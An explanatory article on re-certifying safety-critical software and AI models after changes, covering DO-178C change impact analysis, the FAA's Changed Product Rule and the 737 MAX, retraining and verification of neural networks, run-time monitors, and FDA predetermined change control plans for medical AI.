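# Validating and re-certifying AI models that change after deployment

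## Re-examining what a change touches: recertification of conventional safety-critical software

A safety approval rests on evidence about one version of a system. Developers then patch the software, reconfigure it or retrain the AI model inside it, and the version in use may no longer be the one that the evidence describes. The oldest way to keep an approval valid through such changes is to hold one approved version fixed, trace each proposed change through the design, and re-verify whatever the change can affect, while everything else keeps its approval. Civil aviation has worked this way for decades, and its regulators have documented the procedure in unusual detail.

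The case for re-examining only what a change affects is that an unaltered routine in conventional software will behave as it did before if it has the same inputs, memory and share of processor time. Test results from the old version are therefore still good evidence about the new one, as long as someone has shown that the change does not affect the routine. If nobody can show that, engineers test the routine again.

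The method also matches effort to the risk a change poses, regardless of the change's size. Changing one number in a control limit can deserve more scrutiny than reformatting a thousand lines of maintenance log. In a 2003 order to its certification staff, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ruled out using line counts and similar metrics to decide whether a software change is minor. And the method leaves a record that an outsider can check, showing which items the engineers thought the change affected and what they did about each.

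### Change impact analysis under DO-178C

Engineers call this procedure change impact analysis. For aircraft software, it is covered by DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives for planning, development, verification and configuration management. It becomes more demanding as the software's level rises from E (failure has no effect on safety) to A (failure could be catastrophic).

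RTCA and EUROCAE are not regulators, so the standard gets its standing from two matching documents of 2017. One is the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA still lists as active. The other comes from the EU's aviation safety agency: EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). Both agencies give the same instruction. An applicant who modifies approved software conducts a change impact analysis to establish the extent of the modification, its effects and the verification it calls for. The applicant then carries out that verification and summarises the analysis for the authority. (Neither document is mandatory, though EASA must approve any alternative.)

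The agencies refer applicants to section 12.1 of DO-178C for the analyses themselves, which must be bought from RTCA. The FAA's 2003 order, written for the previous edition, DO-178B, describes the analyses at length and is free. The FAA cancelled that order in its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), moving some of its topics to newer circulars and dropping others.

Under the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), applicants first identify the baseline, which is the released version they will build on. They then list the changes, the problem reports they plan to close and any functions they will add or activate. The list must also include changes outside the source code, such as a new compiler version, a different processor or a configuration setting that activates a dormant function. Items that nobody edited must be listed too if a change affects them.

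Engineers then follow the trace, which in certified software links each system requirement to software requirements, and those to design, source code, object code, test cases and test results. They can work down from an altered requirement to the code and tests, or up from an altered line of code to the requirement it serves.

A change can also spread by routes the trace misses. Data flow analysis finds the components that read a value the changed component writes, and control flow analysis finds the components that call it and the order in which they do so. Timing needs a separate check because a slower routine can make another miss its deadline even if the two share no data. Memory needs one for similar reasons. The FAA's 2003 order gave rough warning thresholds: less than 10 percent of timing margin left, less than 5 percent of memory or input/output margin left, or more than half of the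 coupling coverage analysis to redo. The order's list of ten analyses also covered compilers and other tools, changes to gains, filters and limits, and any weakening of the barriers between parts of a program.

The engineers use these findings to decide which tests to rerun. If A is the code and data that the change affects, and E(t) is what test t exercises, they rerun every t for which E(t) and A overlap, and write new tests for new behaviour. In software engineering, a selection is "safe" when it leaves out no test whose outcome could differ on the new version. Selecting tests by overlap is safe only if everything outside A stays the same. The timing and memory work matters because a test can fail on the new version without touching a changed line. A safe selection catches every fault that the full old suite would have caught, but neither would catch faults in behaviour that the old suite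 never exercised.

The authority sees the outcome in the plan for software aspects of certification or in the software accomplishment summary that closes the project. How closely it reviews a change depends on whether the change is classified as major or minor. Under the 2003 order, an applicant with an FAA-approved classification procedure could implement minor changes without further oversight. For a major change, FAA staff or their designees reviewed the strategy beforehand and checked the documented results afterwards.

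### A worked example

A hypothetical flight-control program at level A has 40 components and 1,200 tests. Noise in the airspeed signal makes the controls twitch, so engineers replace the function that smooths it. The new function's output is steadier but lags the true airspeed by an extra 50 milliseconds.

Three components read the filtered airspeed. The gain schedule sets how strongly the controls respond at a given speed, the overspeed warning alerts the crew, and the maintenance log stores values for mechanics. The calling order stays the same. The control loop must finish within 20 milliseconds, and its worst-case execution time rises from 17.0 to 17.4 milliseconds. The timing margin therefore falls from 15 to 13 percent, which is still above the FAA's old warning threshold.

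| Item | How the change reaches it | What the engineers redo | Credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed filter | They rewrote it | Reviews, 14 old tests, 5 new tests, structural coverage | None |
| Gain schedule | It reads a later signal | 38 tests, stability analysis, simulator runs | Code review and structural coverage |
| Overspeed warning | It may sound later | 24 tests, a check against the delay that the safety assessment allows | Code review and structural coverage |
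| Interfaces between these three | They carry the new values | 24 integration tests | Interface design |
| Maintenance log | It receives the value across a partition boundary | A check that the message format and partition settings are unchanged | All its tests |
| The other 36 components | No path found, apart from shared processor time | Timing measurement of the whole loop | All their tests |

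The engineers rerun 100 of the 1,200 old tests and keep the results of the other 1,100. The gain schedule keeps its credit for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code's internal logic the tests have exercised, because its code has not changed. Under the FAA's 2003 order, a component of an older system that was affected but unchanged might not need a new structural coverage analysis, but applicants still had to test its requirements and its connections to other components.

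The change is very likely major, since the filter feeds components that perform safety-related functions. If the engineers had only adjusted a gain within a range that they had already tested and the FAA had approved, the order would have allowed them to treat the change as minor.

The overspeed warning row needs the most attention. Data flow analysis shows that the warning reads the signal, but nothing in the code shows whether 50 milliseconds matters. To judge that, someone has to know what delay the safety assessment assumed and whether that assumption was sound.

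The maintenance log's row is so short because of partitioning, which gives a piece of software its own memory and guaranteed processor time so that a fault or overrun in other software cannot disturb it. DO-297, an RTCA guidance document of November 2005, uses partitioning as the basis for approving integrated modular avionics, in which many functions share one set of computers. The authority can accept the computing platform, each hosted application, the integrated system and its installation in the aircraft as separate steps, and DO-297 treats changing and reusing a module or application as separate tasks. A supplier who modifies one application re-establishes the case for that application and its integration, and the platform keeps its acceptance. This reduction in work depends on the partitions staying intact, and partitioning does not protect an application from a wrong value that arrives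 through a permitted channel.

Medical and automotive engineers follow much the same logic. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires the manufacturer to analyse how each change request would affect the released software and connected systems. The manufacturer also checks for new causes of hazard and damage to existing risk controls, then repeats any verification that the change has invalidated. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, requires an impact analysis and an authorised decision before anyone implements a change. It uses the term "freedom from interference" for what partitions provide. Device and vehicle law, rather than these standards, determine when a regulator must review the result, whereas in aviation the software analysis is used directly in a legal classification.

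### When a change needs fresh approval

US law divides changes to an aircraft design into minor and major. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the eCFR (a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the federal regulations), defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Using a method the FAA has accepted, a manufacturer can make a minor change before submitting any data. For a major change, it must submit the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify that it has done so.

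Airworthiness standards tighten over time, so a manufacturer that keeps amending an old certificate could in principle build new aircraft to old standards indefinitely. The FAA wrote the Changed Product Rule (section 21.101) in 2000 because incremental changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of application.

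The exceptions are broad. An applicant may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant or that an area is unaffected, or if meeting the new standards would be impractical or add nothing material to safety. A change is automatically significant if the general configuration or the principles of construction are not retained, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Under section 21.19, a change so extensive that it needs a substantially complete investigation of compliance requires a new certificate. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, describes the resulting categories as minor, major but not significant, significant, and substantial (AIA, 2022). Its paper was about security, where it found that impact analysis did not yet match the established processes for software and hardware.

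Software engineers and certification staff both work out what a change touches, the engineers to choose their tests and the certification staff to choose the standard.

### The 737 MAX

On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX by amending the existing 737 certificate. The aircraft was the twelfth derivative of the 737 design (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The type stayed in service until March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). In both accidents a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the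 aircraft was close to a stall.

Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed. It acted only when both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the load on the airframe were high, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests during development then showed a handling weakness at low speed as well. In early 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it and dropped the load condition. Because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act in ordinary flight on the reading of one angle-of-attack sensor, and act again after the pilots had trimmed against it.

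Boeing assessed the larger version of MCAS and judged that the extension did not raise the hazard. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category that did not require a second sensor. The rating relied on pilots recognising a runaway stabiliser and countering it within seconds. The FAA group that decides what pilots must learn agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals while believing that it worked only at high speed. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group.

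The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, that failure also set off several cockpit alerts at once. A month later, a joint review by the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

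Congress delivered the harshest verdict. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by engineers, a lack of transparency by management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists commercial pressure from Airbus's A320neo among the causes the committee named. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the committee's report, so its tone should be discounted somewhat. But its finding about pilot response times, which Business Jet Traveler also highlighted, matches the safety board's.

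### Was the method badly applied?

A defender of change impact analysis can answer that Boeing and the FAA failed to carry it out. This is a strong defence. The FAA's 2003 order was in force throughout the MAX's development. It listed altered failure categories, reduced safety margins, new crew procedures, more pilot workload and different alerts as warning signs that a change could harm safety, and it named changes to limits among the items to analyse. Anyone working through that list should respond to a fourfold increase in how far a function can move the stabiliser by revisiting the safety assessment and showing the FAA the result. Concealment and schedule pressure would also damage any other method of approval.

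This defence does not cover the part of the change that Boeing did re-examine and got wrong. MCAS did what its requirements called for, and investigators did not trace the crashes to a coding error. Tracing the revised requirement through code and tests could have revealed no fault, because that process takes the requirement as given. The mistake was an assumption about how fast a crew would diagnose the problem with several alarms sounding, which an analysis of data flow or timing cannot check. The assumption was not unique to Boeing. The safety board noted that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume prompt and correct pilot responses. A conscientious reviewer with the complete file might have challenged the reliance on a single sensor but, following the guidance of the day, could quite possibly have accepted the assumed response time.

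Poor application of the method left the FAA little chance to object, but it does not fully explain why the analysis was wrong. The later reforms suggest that regulators also saw a gap in the method itself.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires airliner manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the workings and failure modes of any system that acts on the controls without a command from the crew. It also tightened the rules for delegating approvals to manufacturers' own staff. The FAA notes that section 117 required an international team to address concerns about the Changed Product Rule. According to the FAA's (2022) summary, a separate committee recommended systematic human-factors analysis of every safety-critical function and failure mode associated with a change under that rule.

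The disclosure duty directly addresses the communication failure. Fixing the Changed Product Rule has been slow. The international team reported in 2022, and the FAA chartered an advisory committee in April 2024 to turn the team's ideas into rules and guidance. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. In August 2026, the eCFR showed no amendment to section 21.101 after February 2024, and the section's test for a significant change still depended on configuration, construction and assumptions.

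In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), the committee's industry co-chair argued that the existing guidance was written before anyone could have foreseen how far manufacturers would integrate systems that used to be independent. Industry members wrote most of the recommendations, and it is easier for them to blame outdated guidance than poor conduct. In the committee's charter, the FAA had asked for guidance under which engineers evaluate a change at the level of the whole aircraft.

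The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends that applicants classify every component, function or characteristic as directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. The final certification plan could leave nothing undetermined, so anything applicants failed to resolve would count as affected. In the committee's example of a new wing, the wing is directly affected and the fuselage structure that holds it is indirectly affected. The fuselage further forward and aft is undetermined until strain gauges or modelling show where the loads no longer differ from the old ones. Applicants could use old test data with a generous margin as evidence for an affected area, but the area would still be classified as affected.

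Two of the proposals are closely relevant to MCAS. Where a requirement concerns the safety of whole systems, applicants would widen the affected area to include everything that contributes to the same failure. When a software change adds a cockpit alert, they would also consider the crew's overall workload and awareness, including in emergencies. Both proposals extend the analysis from the code to the people using it, which the 737 MAX analysis did not do adequately.

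Another proposal, by contrast, would remove the requirement that the FAA consider related revisions to the regulations when it decides whether a change is significant. The international team wants to keep the requirement, arguing that a new standard can show that an old assumption no longer holds, and it gives crew alerting as an example. The committee, which wants to remove it, argues that no past change became significant on this ground alone, and that one new standard would bring in all the others and discourage safety improvements to older aircraft. The concern about discouraging improvements is reasonable, but crew alerting is an awkward example for the committee because Boeing had obtained an exception for the MAX from parts of the newer crew-alerting standard.

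How much work the four-category scheme would require depends on how well engineers can show where a change stops. In a flight-control program, they can show this with traces, partitions and timing budgets, at least for the code. The committee concedes that in many complex systems, proving an area unchanged would mean repeating nearly the whole demonstration of compliance, so the area counts as affected. This would usually be the case with a neural network, because one round of retraining can shift every weight.

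## Applying change impact analysis to neural networks

Change impact analysis requires engineers to separate what a change affects from what it doesn't, which they usually cannot do when they retrain a neural network. A network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the answers on a set of examples are good enough. Because nearly every weight contributes to nearly every answer, a step that improves one answer also changes others.

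A little calculus gives the size of the shift. Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, and g(x) for its gradient, the list of how strongly f(x) responds to each weight. After one small step of ordinary gradient descent on a new example n, the output on x changes by roughly

Δf(x) ≈ r × Δf(n), where r = (g(x) · g(n)) / (g(n) · g(n))

and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The output on x stays put only if g(x) · g(n) is zero. A programmer can arrange this in conventional software by putting the night-time code in a branch that daytime inputs never reach. In a network, an exact zero would be a coincidence. Suppose the network estimates a distance, n is a photograph taken at night, x is one taken at noon, and the two products come to −2 and 40. A step that moves the night estimate by 1 metre then moves the noon estimate by 5 centimetres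 in the opposite direction. Over thousands of steps such side effects may cancel or add up, and an engineer cannot tell which by looking at the photographs.

By 2015 machine-learning engineers had a slogan, "changing anything changes everything", which they applied to inputs, training settings and data. For example, adding one input signal can alter how much a model relies on all the others. The slogan exaggerates a little, since a modest update usually leaves most of a model's answers unchanged, but nobody knows in advance which ones will change.

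Retraining affects all of a network's weights, and every test exercises most of them, so selecting tests by their overlap with the change means rerunning the whole suite. This is often practical, because a computer can process tens of thousands of stored images overnight. The bigger problem is losing the argument that results on tested inputs carry over to untested ones. For conventional code, that argument rests on reviews, tracing and structural coverage. A network's code is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single image may exercise all of it, so full structural coverage is little evidence of how the network will handle other images.

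The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also places the break in traceability at the low-level requirements. In a trained network, these are the learned algorithm itself, perhaps thousands of weights that nobody can trace to higher-level requirements. Failure analysis is also harder because engineers may be unable to identify the network's anomalous behaviour beforehand.

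### Tracing through the data

Engineers therefore trace what produced the weights. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. EASA set out a process for it, called "learning assurance", in its March 2024 concept paper on AI.

The chain starts with the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system must work. Engineers derive data requirements from it, such as how many images they need of each kind of runway in each kind of weather. They record where the data came from, who labelled it and which part they held back for testing. They fix the training procedure, including the software, the settings and the random seed. Training produces the model, which they convert into the executable that runs on the aircraft, often after rounding the weights to save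 memory. DO-178C and similar standards still work for the executable, although the FAA notes that the executable's requirements trace only as far as the definition of the model.

These links are useful for tasks such as finding which model versions were trained on a batch of wrong labels. But a link between a data requirement and a model's behaviour is statistical. A data set with plenty of wet runways makes good performance on wet runways likely, but only a test of the finished model can confirm it.

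### A worked example: night images for a runway detector

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility among the tasks for which aviation is adopting machine learning. A hypothetical detector finds the corners of a runway in a camera image and uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. It is approved for daylight only, and its test set contains 40,000 daytime images. The developer adds 50,000 night images to the training data and retrains the network, starting from the approved weights.

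| Item | What changes | What the engineers redo | Credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | It now includes darkness, twilight and runway lights | Definition of the new conditions, safety assessment for night approaches | Daytime limits on weather, distance and approach angle |
| Data | 50,000 images join the set | Coverage by airport, lighting and weather; label checks; separation of training and test airports | Labels and origin records of the day images |
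| Training procedure | The mix of images and the number of steps | Justification of the new settings, repeat runs with other random seeds | Checks on the training software, if it is the same version |
| Trained model | Every weight | All 40,000 day tests, new night and twilight tests, tests with blurred and partly hidden runways | None |
| Deployed executable | The stored weights | Comparison of its outputs with the trained model's, a timing run | Code reviews and structural coverage |
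| Installed system | The size and pattern of the errors that reach other systems | Night flights, a sample of day approaches, alert thresholds | Camera mounting, wiring and electrical tests |

Credit from the earlier certification still applies to the old data and the code that runs the model, but not to the network itself. This is a problem because the safety-relevant behaviour comes from the network.

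Suppose the old version failed on 200 of the day images and the new one fails on 180. The new version fails less often overall, but 60 of its 180 failures are on images that the old version got right, and 45 of those 60 show low sun on a wet runway. The engineers suspect that the network now mistakes glare for runway lamps. They can check the training data for the cause, add more wet daytime images and retrain. Then they have to run all 40,000 day tests again, because retraining has also changed every weight.

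Rare conditions are harder to test. If only 30 of the day images show snow and the new version passes them all, the true failure rate in snow could still be about 10 percent, because the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3/n when n independent tests produce no failures. The old version might have made 2,000 safe approaches in snow while in service. That history would still count for unaltered conventional code, but the retrained network has different weights, and the engineers have no accepted method for judging how far to discount the earlier evidence.

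### Learning after approval: the rules in late 2026

The FAA divides AI into "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, and "learning" systems, which keep changing. Other writers call the first kind locked models and the second kind adaptive models. The roadmap was first released in August 2024, according to an FAA briefing (FAA, 2024).

Under the FAA's roadmap, a developer of learned AI may collect data in service and train an update, but each new version goes through safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often the developer can release one. The FAA recognizes the problem of incremental approval and says future methods should give "sufficient and proportional strategies" for assuring a revision, but the roadmap does not supply them.

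Learning AI changes in flight, so nobody can qualify each version, and the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests it may require new regulations, such as rules on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Meanwhile, the agency prefers to gain experience on low-risk functions and handles each project through tailored issue papers. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts of any kind.

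EASA is further along with its rulemaking. It wrote its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will address reinforcement learning and generative AI later. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that by September the agency had not yet replied to them or issued a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

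In June 2026 EASA also released a new draft of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer can use it in a simulator and freeze the model before approval, so its inclusion does not necessarily mean that EASA is opening the way to systems that learn in flight. EASA's earlier guidance assumed that models would be frozen before approval.

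The industry standard meant to fill in the detail is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee formed in 2019 limited the first edition to models trained before use. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. That month's slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but the committee's page on EUROCAE's website lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the final text has appeared. A 2024 NASA report on the evidence needed for certification also concentrates on static networks trained offline. Aviation sources therefore offer plenty of material on approving a network once, much less on approving its successor, and almost nothing usable on a network that changes continuously.

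In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and covers data, training, testing and measures during operation, so a manufacturer can fit field monitoring and retraining into one safety lifecycle. Like ISO 26262, it does not specify when an authority must repeat its review. The document is provisional, with a first term of three years, so ISO has to renew, convert or withdraw it around the end of 2027.

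### Reusing the old proof

If engineers cannot show that a change does not affect a behaviour, they might still be able to use formal verification to show, with little effort, that the behaviour holds in the new version. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. A typical property is that the digit 7 keeps the highest score no matter how an image's pixels are altered within a small limit.

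In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) built a tool called IVAN that reuses such a proof from an old network to verify an updated one. Like the FAA, they start from the difficulty that most network updates change weights across one or many layers, whereas edits to programs are often local.

The underlying method is branch and bound. The verifier computes a cautious lower bound on the quantity that has to stay positive. If the bound is too loose to prove that it does, the verifier picks a unit of the network and splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the unit's input is negative. It repeats this until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. The splits form a tree, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with each unit.

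IVAN keeps the tree from the old proof, removes splits that achieved little, and starts the new network's proof from what is left. In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch takes nine bound calculations, reusing the tree takes five, and reusing the pruned tree takes three. Those three are still new calculations on the new weights. IVAN therefore reuses the plan for the proof, whereas conventional change impact analysis reuses the old result itself.

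IVAN's speed gains are modest. It was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting over on image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits. It was 3.8 times as fast on 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance. In the best single case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

Rounding is a small change, though. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2 percent, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as starting from scratch on the five image networks. At 10 percent, it was slower on four of the five because the old tree no longer guided the search well. They point out that even the 2 percent test alters a network more than fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of data, commonly does. A developer adding a whole new operating condition, such as night, should probably not assume that the weights will change only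 slightly.

Later work has not changed the situation much. One method stores "templates", regions in a middle layer from which a verifier has already proved that the output is safe. A new query that lands inside a template needs no further work. If 60 percent of queries match a template after the second of seven layers, the verifier skips about 43 percent of the calculation. If only 10 percent match, it skips about 7 percent, and making and checking templates can take longer than the time saved. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied networks of seven layers with 200 neurons each and found that match rates varied widely with the training method and the data. Their improved tool, which skips templates where they are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. *Incremental Neural Network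 Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) achieves speed-ups of up to 1.9 times, but its method reuses work between related queries on one unchanged network.

Large language models are far larger and more complex than the networks in these experiments. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward units each, or about 459,000 in total. That is 48 times as many units as in the largest network IVAN handled, and the model evaluates them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. Its attention layers also multiply signals together, which the ReLU networks in these experiments do not do.

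Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but not with specifying the property to verify. A verifier can check "the correct digit keeps the highest score" because it is an inequality, but nobody has written an inequality for "the model gives no usable help with making a poison".

### Freezing most of the network

There is one setting in which an old result survives without any new calculation. Ugare and colleagues prove it for updates that alter only the last layer. Let m be the margin by which the old proof succeeded, s the largest signal that can reach the last layer from the inputs in question, and c the length of the vector that defines the property. The old verdict holds for any update whose total size, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, is at most

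δ = m / (c × s)

Such an update cannot move the tested quantity by more than the margin. Suppose the property compares two scores, so that c is about 1.41. If m = 6 and s = 50, then δ is about 0.085. If the update is spread evenly over a last layer of 1,000 weights, each weight can move by less than 0.003. Properties that the verifier proved by a thin margin allow even smaller changes.

Freezing can also separate functions. If two small output networks share a frozen image encoder, retraining one leaves the other's outputs unchanged. The developer of the runway detector could also keep the daytime network untouched, train a second network for night, and use conventional code to choose between them based on the sun's elevation. All the daytime evidence would remain valid, and the engineers would have to test the night network, the switch and the twilight conditions around it. This design uses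 more memory, and the daytime network doesn't improve with the new data, but that seems a good trade for a safety-critical function.

Developers of language models often freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. This saves memory and computing time, but it does not confine the effects of the change to one part of the model, because the adapter usually sits inside layers used to produce every answer. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place the whole model needs testing, because even small fine-tunes can do harm well outside their subject.

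### A fallback that does not depend on the network

Engineers can also make a safety argument that does not depend on the network. They add a simple monitor and a simple backup controller, which they can certify by conventional means. The monitor lets the network act while the aircraft is inside a safe region and switches control to the backup before the aircraft leaves that region. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and ASTM International's standard F3269 describes a version for aircraft called run-time assurance. Like partitioning, it lets the developer replace the network without redoing the safety argument for the rest of the system.

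If the engineers proved that the monitor and backup keep the aircraft safe whatever the network outputs, the proof still holds after retraining. But if they measured that the monitor catches 99 percent of the network's errors, that figure applies only to the old network. The retrained network may make fewer errors, but the monitor may miss a larger share of them.

For the runway detector, a monitor could compare the network's position estimate with satellite navigation and order a go-around if the two differ by more than 10 metres. It has to do so early enough for the aircraft to climb away. Every extra go-around adds workload and some risk, so the engineers would still test how often a retrained network triggers one. A more basic problem is that the aircraft hardly needs the network if satellite navigation is accurate and reliable enough to check it on every approach. Networks tend to be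 most useful where no simple check exists.

That objection is strongest for language models. A chatbot can easily fall back on refusing, and a model acting as an agent can stop. But they lack a simple monitor, because judging whether a paragraph is dangerous generally takes another trained model, whose updates raise the same questions. Actions are easier to restrict than text. A conventional permission check can keep an agent out of a payment system or a production server regardless of which weights are running, though it doesn't assess the content of an email that the agent has permission to send.

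## Approving changes in advance: predetermined change control plans for medical AI

Because retraining can shift every weight in a network, a regulator that reviews each significant change would have to review nearly every retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The plan lists specific future changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what results the new version must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without applying again.

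The main argument for such plans is that repeated applications delay improvements. The FDA (2026) received GE's application for AIR Recon DL, software for magnetic resonance imaging, in November 2025 and cleared the software in August 2026. That is only one case, but a manufacturer facing a wait that long may well leave a known weakness in place. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns of regulatory bottlenecks for software that its makers improve in small steps.

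A plan also commits the manufacturer to a test and a pass mark before anyone knows the result. In an ordinary application, the manufacturer sees its results first and then argues that they are good enough.

The price is that the FDA does not see the results before patients are exposed to the new version. The manufacturer still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own files. Much therefore depends on the company's quality system, its internal procedures for controlling design and production. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing breaks the quality rules. (In a separate pilot, the agency went further and tried certifying developers themselves.)

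### From discussion paper to law

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. US law generally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new application. The section covers all devices, with or without AI. It also lets the FDA require labelling and performance standards, as well as notification if a device stops working as intended under its plan.

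The FDA gave detailed advice for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it issued in draft in April 2023 and finalised on 4 December 2024. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the new edition for manufacturers in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance is not binding, although section 515C is. Plans are also optional, as agency staff stressed in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

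### What goes into a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each change, the reason for it and the performance it should produce. The FDA recommends including a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, so "We will improve the model as data become available" would be too vague.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four subjects:

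- how the manufacturer will collect, label and separate new data
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger retraining
- which tests, statistics and pass marks it will use
- how it will deliver the update, inform users and monitor the result

Tests have to cover what the change might damage as well as what it should improve. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because a comparison with the most recent version alone would miss small losses in performance that add up over a series of updates.

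The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all. The manufacturer also explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks. This is a kind of change impact analysis, but it is written before the new weights exist, so the manufacturer can only reason about likely side effects and has to rely on the tests to find the actual ones.

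FDA reviewers can ask the manufacturer to revise its change control plan. If they cannot agree on the revisions, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and the agency may authorise the device without it. Changing the plan later generally requires a new application, since loosening a pass mark could matter as much as changing the model.

### Which changes qualify

A planned change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and it must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA names three suitable types of change: retraining on the same kind of input to improve performance; accepting new or altered inputs, such as data from another make of scanner; and making certain changes in use, such as better supporting a patient group the device already serves.

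| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that cuts false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | A claim that the model now predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analyser | Use on phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with one condition at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
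| Feeding-tube detector | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs in the same X-rays |

In the example, the collapsed-lung function is as accurate as the feeding-tube function, but it needs a new application because the FDA never reviewed that use. The ventilator update also fell outside the plan, even though the plan listed the change, because the manufacturer had to replace the method for establishing the right answer.

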